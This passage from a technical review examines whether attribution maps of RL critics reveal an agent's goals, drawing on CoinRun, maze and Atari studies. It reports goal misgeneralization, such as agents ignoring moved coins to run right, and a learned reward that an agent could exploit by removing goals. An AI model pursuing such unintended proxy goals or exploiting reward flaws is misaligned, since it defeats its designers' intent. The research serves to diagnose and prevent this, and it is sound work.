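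| Displayed score | Masking objects | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The gradient maps have the most consistent correlations, but they account for only 7% to 8% of the variation. The main text calls the object-masking correlations insignificant in all but one case, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. These p-values probably exaggerate the evidence, because successive time steps in a game are not independent.

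The maps marked the score, and changing the score changed the agent's behaviour, so in that respect they were accurate. They could not show how the agent used the score. An agent that looks up its next move from the score may be just as sensitive to an unfamiliar score as to a familiar one, but respond to the unfamiliar one with a bad move.

In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to have stronger colour on the map, which suggested the agent had learned to watch for close ones. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and colour of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer or farther away. The table gives the range of the five correlations between distance and colour. A negative number means closer enemies had stronger colour.

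| Map | Ordinary play | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Masking objects | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blurring | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for all five |

(The −0.298 has a p-value of 0.35, which would fit −0.030, so it is probably a misprint.)

In ordinary play, the blurring and gradient maps showed slightly stronger colour on closer enemies. With blurring, this pattern largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, so distance itself probably did not cause it. The gradient result is harder to use because the appendix lists a slope of 0 with a p-value of 0 for every enemy, which an ordinary regression cannot produce.

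The gradient maps in both Amidar experiments explain the action scores, not V. The results apply to V only if the critic uses the shared layers similarly. The expected pattern may also differ for V. If an agent always escapes, a nearby enemy doesn't reduce its future reward, so a good critic could ignore the enemy's distance even while the actor depends on it.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. They suggest writing each hypothesis so that an experiment can refute it. The hypothesis should state that a named object is strongly coloured on the map because the agent has learned a certain representation, and that this representation leads to a certain behaviour. Huber and colleagues reply that when such a hypothesis fails, the person may have misread an accurate map. Maps can also be useful without a correct explanation,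 as when Rosynski and colleagues used them to find coding errors.

### Following attention through training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines maps with experiments of this kind. It tracks each object's share of the total attribution during training. Its main attribution method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. The 50 test inputs stay the same throughout, so any change in the shares comes from the network's weights.

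In the study, researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the attribution for agents trained with the two algorithms that learn Q-values, and about 20% for agents trained with the two actor-critic algorithms, one of them PPO. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The Q-value agents lost nearly all of their reward at some stages of training, while the actor-critic agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

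Part of the difference came from the Q-value algorithms' store of past experience, which they reuse during training. With a larger store, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to 60%. A smaller store made one of the two algorithms more robust to the colour change but had less effect on the other.

A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) had introduced this version in an earlier study of the actor alone. Some agents trained with a second ball that gave no reward, and others with one that gave a point for each hit. The researchers then set up 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of attribution. Those trained with the unrewarded second ball still gave it some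 attribution and sometimes went for it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

The 2025 study tests its maps against behaviour. It also repeated the main comparisons with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, which gave similar patterns but different amounts of attribution. In Pong, for example, these three methods put more than 60% of the attribution on the background. The study did not run the weight-randomization test, but each trajectory starts from an untrained network, which allows a similar comparison.

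None of this directly tests a map of V. In the actor-critic agents, the researchers measured attribution for the last hidden layer that the actor and critic share. The colour change shows that the Q-value agents needed the bricks' usual appearance to play well, but nobody recorded how it affected a critic's estimate.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of these failures are unavoidable. Its main theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and the Shapley method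 SHAP have both properties.

The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary within some range around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside that range. A black baseline usually meets this condition for a bright pixel.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the present input with many different behaviours farther away. Networks of rectified linear units meet this condition if they are large enough.

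Two critics can give a patch the same attribution even if brightening it slightly would raise V for one and lower it for the other. Suppose the patch has a brightness of 0.6 and the baseline is black. For the first critic, V rises by 1 per unit of brightness throughout. For the second, V rises by 2 per unit up to a brightness of 0.4, then falls by 1 per unit. At a brightness of 0.6, V is 0.6 above its baseline value for both critics, so both give the patch an attribution of +0.6.

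The theorem generalizes this example. Under its assumptions, no rule that uses only the attributions is guaranteed to distinguish two such behaviours better than random guessing for every model in the class. A rule might still work for the critics that training usually produces, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight datasets.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues think plain gradients are often more reliable than complete methods for questions about behaviour near the current input. The theorem also doesn't rule out measuring a coin's total effect on V with a coin-free scene as the baseline. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model on many altered inputs to answer it.

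*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here, "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and doesn't refer to the sum of the attributions. In the coin and wall example, one critic that fits the training data relies only on the coin, and another relies only on the wall. A faithful ranking must put the coin first for one critic and the wall first for the other, so it can't stay the same across equally good critics. Leaving the two features unranked would make the ranking stable but incomplete.

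### A test protocol for a value map

These steps apply the tests to a map of V, using a coin as the example:

1. **Write down a prediction that could fail.** For example, removing the coin will lower V by at least 0.5 in most frames, wherever the coin is.
2. **Scramble the critic.** Randomize the layers that produce V, then the shared layers from the top down, using several sets of random weights. Compare signed and absolute maps separately, and compare the original map with an edge filter. If the map hardly changes, don't use it as evidence about V.
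3. **Cover the highest-ranked pixels.** Use at least two kinds of filling and record the absolute change in V. The map should do better than both a random ranking and the edge filter with each filling.
4. **Change the game.** Have it draw the scene without the coin, with the coin elsewhere and with another object in its place, much as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. Record V and the action probabilities for each scene, then let the agent play on many times and record the average return. If V changes but the return doesn't, the critic is wrong about the coin. If V changes but the action probabilities don't, the critic depends on the coin in a way that the actor does not.
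5. **Repeat the tests** on many frames and on agents trained from different random starting weights, and publish the predictions that failed along with those that succeeded.

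## What value maps show about what an agent values

A strong patch of colour on a coin means that the critic's output is sensitive to the coin's pixels, but not necessarily that the agent is trying to get the coin. The table separates four things that are easy to confuse when inferring a goal from a map, using CoinRun as the example.

| | In CoinRun | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 points for touching the coin | Read the game's code |
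| Prediction | V, the critic's estimate of future reward | Run the critic on a frame |
| Features behind the prediction | Anything in the frame that affects V, such as the coin or the end wall | Change one thing and run the critic again |
| Goal | Whatever the agent keeps heading for when circumstances change | Change the game and watch the agent |

A value attribution map is direct evidence only about the features behind the prediction.

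Langosco and colleagues define a goal by behaviour, without using V. They ask whether a path through a game is better explained by an agent pursuing some goal from a list of candidates or by a simple device choosing each move by a fixed rule. If the goal-based explanation fits better but the agent earns little reward in a changed environment, they call this goal misgeneralization.

The researchers tested the definition on paths they had constructed in a 20 by 20 grid. One path led efficiently to where the goal had been during training, although the goal had since moved, and this path was about 8 million times more probable under the goal-based explanation than under the device explanation. By the same calculation, a random path had about a 93% probability of coming from a device. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so for CoinRun the researchers changed the game and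 watched what the agent did.

### Why a good predictor need not be a goal

Suppose a CoinRun agent is certain to reach the coin. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, V should be about 9.9 when the coin is ten steps away, 9.0 at 100 steps and 6.1 at 500. The risk of dying on the way lowers V further. If the agent has 200 steps and four obstacles ahead, and survives each obstacle 95% of the time, V should be 10 × 0.999²⁰⁰ × 0.95⁴, or about 6.7. Once it has passed all four and has 20 steps left, V should be about 9.8.

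V has risen by 3.1 points, although the agent may not have seen the coin yet. An accurate critic should therefore respond to any sign of progress, such as the end wall appearing or the last enemy disappearing from view. The agent may not value these signs in themselves, even though they predict reward.

An accurate critic doesn't help identify the agent's goal either. Suppose one agent seeks coins and another seeks end walls. If the coin is always at the end wall, both agents can play every training level identically. The true value of every training frame is then the same for both, so two perfectly accurate critics would agree on all of these frames. Their maps could still differ, because training leaves many pixel gradients undetermined, but the difference would not show which agent seeks coins.

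### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by placing the coin at a random reachable spot in the test levels. The trained agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident. The trained agent touched it more often than that, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the coin.

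When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin much less often in the test levels.

On the value maps, the end wall was strongly coloured in both training and test levels, while coins, enemies and buzzsaws were strongly coloured only occasionally. From the maps alone, Langosco and colleagues concluded only that the wall appeared more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the wall covers more pixels and the blur they applied to the maps favours large areas.

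They then measured V directly on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. V was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the occasional patches on coins did not correspond to a clear average effect on V. The coin could still have raised V in some frames and lowered it in others.

An accurate critic could produce part of this result. V should predict the reward this agent will collect, and this agent mostly runs past coins. A coin in the middle of a level should therefore raise V only in proportion to the chance that the agent bumps into it. The critic is clearly wrong at the end of the level. Its estimates are highest there, but an agent that has passed the coin and will not turn back can expect no reward, so V should be zero.

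The end of a level differs from the rest in other ways besides the wall, so Langosco and colleagues also made a version of the game in which the agent could walk through the end wall. In a typical attempt, V peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall. The agent went straight through and kept moving right. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, so the true rate of stopping there is probably below 3%.

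If the agent had sought the states with the highest V, it would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Neither had learned to depend on the coin as the designers intended. The test rules out the wall as the actor's target, but it can't distinguish "move right" from similar descriptions, such as "move away from the start".

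### How the actor and critic can come apart

Although the critic's estimates helped to train the actor, an actor that simply tends to move right is consistent with a critic that responds to the wall. In training, the agent never saw what lay beyond the wall, and moving right nearly always led to a higher V.

Suppose that V is 9.9 beside the permeable wall and 9.0 just past it. For the step through the wall, PPO computes a difference of 0.999 × 9.0 − 9.9, or about −0.9. If the agent had met permeable walls during training, this negative signal would at first have discouraged it from going through them. After training, V no longer affects the agent's actions, so the signal wouldn't discourage it.

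Even a perfectly accurate map of V could not have shown the actor's rule, and a map of the actor might not have shown it either. If the actor adds a fixed bonus of 2 to the score for moving right, whatever is on the screen, that bonus adds no colour to a map of the action scores, because the gradient of a constant is zero. The map would mark the things that make the actor briefly act differently, such as a buzzsaw it has to jump over.

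The actor and critic also need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only needs to know whether to accept or reject the current part. To predict its total reward, it also benefits from knowing how many parts are still to come.

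The experiment compared PPO agents trained on Procgen games with and without a trunk shared by the actor and critic. The table shows how much information the actor's and critic's internal features gained or lost when the two were separated.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two frames | +23% | −48% |
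| Whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Separating the actor and critic left the critic with more information about the particular level and less about actions, and had the opposite effect on the actor. Both carried more information about value, so value remained relevant to the actor. These measurements show what information is present, but an actor may not use all of it. Langosco and colleagues' agent had a shared trunk, so the measurements don't apply to it directly, but they suggest that the two training objectives favour different features.

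In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value estimates inside agents that play Pong, mainly one with separate actor and critic networks. They found a value-like signal in the critic's network without telling the search method what the value was. In the actor's network, they found one only when they trained the method on the critic's outputs. Without that training, the method picked up which side the ball was on and which way it was moving. The work is exploratory and makes no quantitative comparison. The critic was also a poor predictor, giving nearly constant values until the ball had passed the paddle.

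### The coin that lost its colour

The year before the CoinRun paper appeared, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) posted an earlier version of the work on a forum as *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. It used attributions from a hidden layer instead of pixel gradients. They took the published agent and tools from *Understanding RL Vision* and applied them to levels where the coin had been moved. Coins usually had a positive attribution in *Understanding RL Vision*, but in these levels the coin generally no longer had any.

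The features also became harder to interpret. One feature had clearly responded to coins in ordinary levels, but in the altered levels several did, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco called these results "somewhat inconclusive". They got a clearer result by tracking V through a single attempt at a level. V may have responded to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall on the far right.

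They also checked the published agent and found that, like their own, it ignored moved coins and ran to the end of the level. So an agent's critic can give coins positive attribution on ordinary levels even though the agent does not go after coins.

Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers who had built the tools, agreed in a comment that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But Hilton pointed out that the comparison of attributions had several problems:

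- The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, which has the two speed squares in the corner. The altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks them. Moving the coin was therefore not the only change.
- jbkjr and Langosco used the altered levels both to choose which features to display and to compute the attributions. The coin feature might still have had some attribution there, but too little for the method to select it.
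- A lower attribution can have two causes. The coin detector may respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers may give its response less weight.
- The tools illustrate each feature with the images that activate it most. A feature with only a small weight on coins could therefore have coins in most of its example images.

The missing squares could matter a great deal because the background shows through in their place, and the network might process a dark background as a black square, which signals fast movement.

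A lower attribution can have two causes. Suppose a coin in its usual place activates the detector at 2.0 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to V, for an attribution of 1.0. If the attribution falls to 0.2 when the coin moves, the activation may have dropped to 0.4, or it may still be 2.0 with each unit now adding only 0.1. In the first case, the critic detects the coin poorly in its new place. In the second, it detects the coin as well as before, but the coin has little effect on V.

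A researcher can tell these cases apart by recording the activation and the slope separately. A cleaner experiment would use the original game with its speed squares, choose the features on ordinary levels, and then move only the coin.

### Maps of learned rewards

CoinRun's programmers wrote its reward rule. When nobody can write down the desired reward, researchers can train a network to estimate it from examples or human judgements. A map of this network is more directly related to what an agent is trained to pursue than a value map is, because the network's output is used as the agent's reward. Objectives may also be simpler than the behaviour that achieves them.

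Michaud, Gleave and Russell tested this in a small grid world in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). The agent received a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. They trained a network to predict the reward for each move from the images before and after it. The game's own code computes the reward by checking where the goal was in the first image and whether the agent is covering it in the second.

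The gradient map showed that the network was mainly sensitive to the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a different rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move, and 1 if it isn't. The two rules agree in training, because the agent hides the block when it reaches it. To test the guess, they constructed images that would never occur in the game:

- With no goal block anywhere, the network's output was close to 1, although it should have been 0.
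- With two goal blocks, one of which the agent had just covered, the output was close to 0, although it should have been 1.
- With many goal blocks, the output was strongly negative.

The map suggested a specific hypothesis, which is what maps do well. The gradient's magnitude showed where the network was sensitive, and the constructed images showed that the network was responding to the absence of a goal.

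But the wrong rule did not necessarily produce a wrong goal. In a new version of the game with goals in both corners, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values for all other moves. Agents trained on these outputs did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal quickly is still the best plan when every other move has a negative value. The rule would fail badly if the game contained an object that removed all the goals, because an agent trained on the network's outputs would have a reason to use it.

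Atari games gave a similar result. In Seaquest, blurring showed that the learned reward depended most on the score display, which changes as soon as the player scores. In Breakout, the display changes one step late, and the learned reward depended mostly on the ball. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Seaquest network's outputs became much noisier, while the Breakout network's stayed the same. The table gives the true returns of agents trained with and without the display.

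| Game | Trained on | Score visible | Score removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | True reward | 360.3 | 258.5 | −28% |
| Breakout | Learned reward | 141.9 | 90.1 | −37% |
| Seaquest | True reward | 1,746 | 934 | −47% |
| Seaquest | Learned reward | 712 | 540 | −24% |

The Seaquest agents lost the smallest share of their return, although one might have expected from the maps that the learned reward for Seaquest would suffer most. These are single figures without error bars, so the ranking may not be reliable, but they don't support a simple link between a feature's colour on the map and its importance for the resulting behaviour.

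Michaud and colleagues explain that attribution methods treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by 100 changes the outputs greatly but leaves the best behaviour the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may completely change the best behaviour, even if the outputs barely change.

They also mention a known result, called potential shaping. A designer can choose any function Φ of the state, set it to zero at the end of the game, and replace each reward r with

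$$r' = r+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where s is the state before the move and s′ the state after it. The best behaviour is unchanged. When the new rewards are added up over a whole game, with discounting, all the terms in Φ cancel except the first, so for any policy π,

$$V'^{\,\pi}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose Φ is 3 in levels with a blue sky and 0 in all others. In blue-sky levels, the designer subtracts 0.003 points at each step and 3 points when the game ends. The discounted total is exactly 3 points however the agent plays. An accurate critic's output must now depend on the sky, because V is 3 points lower when the sky is blue. The map may therefore show strong colour all over the sky, even though the agent has no more reason than before to care about it.

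### When the goal is a colour channel

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent seemed to have learned to pursue a colour instead of a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more specific explanation after training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They first noticed that shrinking each frame to 64 by 64 pixels made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They redesigned the objects in pure colours and made the mazes smaller, which cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes.

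On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent can detect a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, most preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose it over the gem. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line on a black background, and many had no strong preference.

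Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), so the apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from an arbitrary choice of colour channel during training. That choice alone can't explain the behaviour of one agent, which preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem.

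An ordinary attribution map combines the colour channels, so it would hide which one an agent uses. Suppose a yellow pixel's red, green and blue gradients are 0.9, 0 and 0 for an agent that uses the red channel, and 0, 0.9 and 0 for one that uses the green channel. Averaging the channels gives 0.3 for both agents, and taking the largest absolute value gives 0.9 for both. A separate map for each channel would distinguish them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied behaviour, so a researcher examining a critic would also need to check that it used the same channel as the actor.

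A value map describes one trained agent, and another agent from the same training procedure may pursue something else. In a further experiment with 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

### Other evidence about goals since 2023

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment similar to the one with the moved coin, in which a simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. Agents depended heavily on their sense of the arm's position when the buttons stayed in fixed places, but attribution to the buttons rose significantly when the buttons moved by up to 10 centimetres during training.

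This suggests that the first group had learned where the buttons were instead of looking for them. But the task with moving buttons was also much harder, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4, so the groups differed in skill as well as in what they had to look at. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones. According to the study, attribution alone can't establish whether a policy uses a feature.

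*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) tracked the attribution maps of five CoinRun agents during training. Maps of an agent that received extra reward for unpredictable events became concentrated on platform edges and collectable objects, and covered 37.6% of the frame, compared with 31.5% for an ordinary PPO agent. The agents trained on 10 levels for 1 million steps, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin stayed in its usual place, so the maps can't show whether any of the agents would have followed it if it had been moved.

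Other researchers have looked for goals by changing the network itself. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that track a piece of cheese in an agent trained to find it. Changing one of these channels was enough to send the agent towards another square that the researchers chose. On a scale where 1 means the agent always followed the path to the chosen square, the average was 0.647 for one channel and 0.695 for all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

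*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes an agent trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. With all locks removed, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time.

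Such edits test the actor directly, which a map of V can't do. But they can push activations outside their normal range, so the network may respond in ways it never does in ordinary play. Setting activations to zero in chosen parts of the maze is less likely to cause this problem, because zero is a normal value. In the thesis, this reliably sent the agent to the part the researcher had left unchanged.

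### Predicting goals before they appear

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history, without maps or any other access to the network. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, with either one target or two in succession. They then had each agent choose between objects in 276 pairs, many with colours or shapes it had never seen.

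The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}.$$

A difference of 1 between the scores corresponds to a 73% chance of choosing A. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others.

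Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second, even when the second target shared no features with the first. If the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second target's other feature. Shape generally had more influence than colour, unlike in Langosco and colleagues' maze. These agents saw images with twice the resolution in each direction, which may have made shapes easier to recognize.

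Brown and Young then built a model that represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. After they fitted it to agents with one training stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not capture the effect of order properly. The study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each agent.

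The goal an agent learns also depends on how often its training levels distinguish between the possible goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In one experiment, the remaining levels placed it within a larger region around that corner. Whatever the size of that region, agents trained on a fixed random mix of levels did poorly when the cheese could be anywhere. Methods that adapted the choice of levels during training increased the share of levels that distinguished the goals, and sometimes solved the problem.

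Behaviour also has limits as evidence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that knows exactly what its actions do in its training environment and always chooses what it expects to be best. Even complete data on its behaviour there may not determine what it would choose if the environment changed, because agents with different internal models of the world can behave identically in training.

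In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. It is then deployed for patients who take a drug that keeps their blood pressure constant. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the observed data are consistent with the system rating the second treatment anywhere from 0.4 below to 0.8 above the first, so an observer can't rule out either choice. An observer has the same problem with a CoinRun agent that has only played levels with the coin at the end wall, and can get the missing data by moving the coin.

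### Questions for a value map

The table lists common questions about an agent, how far a researcher can answer each one from a value map, and what else they would need. The entries apply to maps that have passed the faithfulness tests described earlier.

| Question | What a value map can do | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which pixels would change V most if their brightness changed slightly? | Answer it, if the researcher uses raw gradients | None for that frame and that critic |
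| Is V more sensitive to the same pixels in one frame than in another? | Answer it, if both maps share a scale | None for those two frames |
| Does V depend on the coin or on the end wall? | Suggest an answer | V for scenes with neither, one or both |
| Is there a mistake in the critic's code or training? | Suggest where to look | A check of the code and a new training run |
| Does the coin raise or lower V? | Suggest an answer at best, since the sign of a pixel gradient can mislead | V with and without the coin |
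| Is an object good or bad for the agent? | Not address it | The return with and without the object |
| Does the actor use the same features as the critic? | Not address it | Action probabilities and behaviour after changing each feature |
| What goal does the agent pursue? | Not address it | Levels in which the possible goals are in different places |
| Would another agent with the same training pursue the same goal? | Not address it | Many agents trained from different random seeds |
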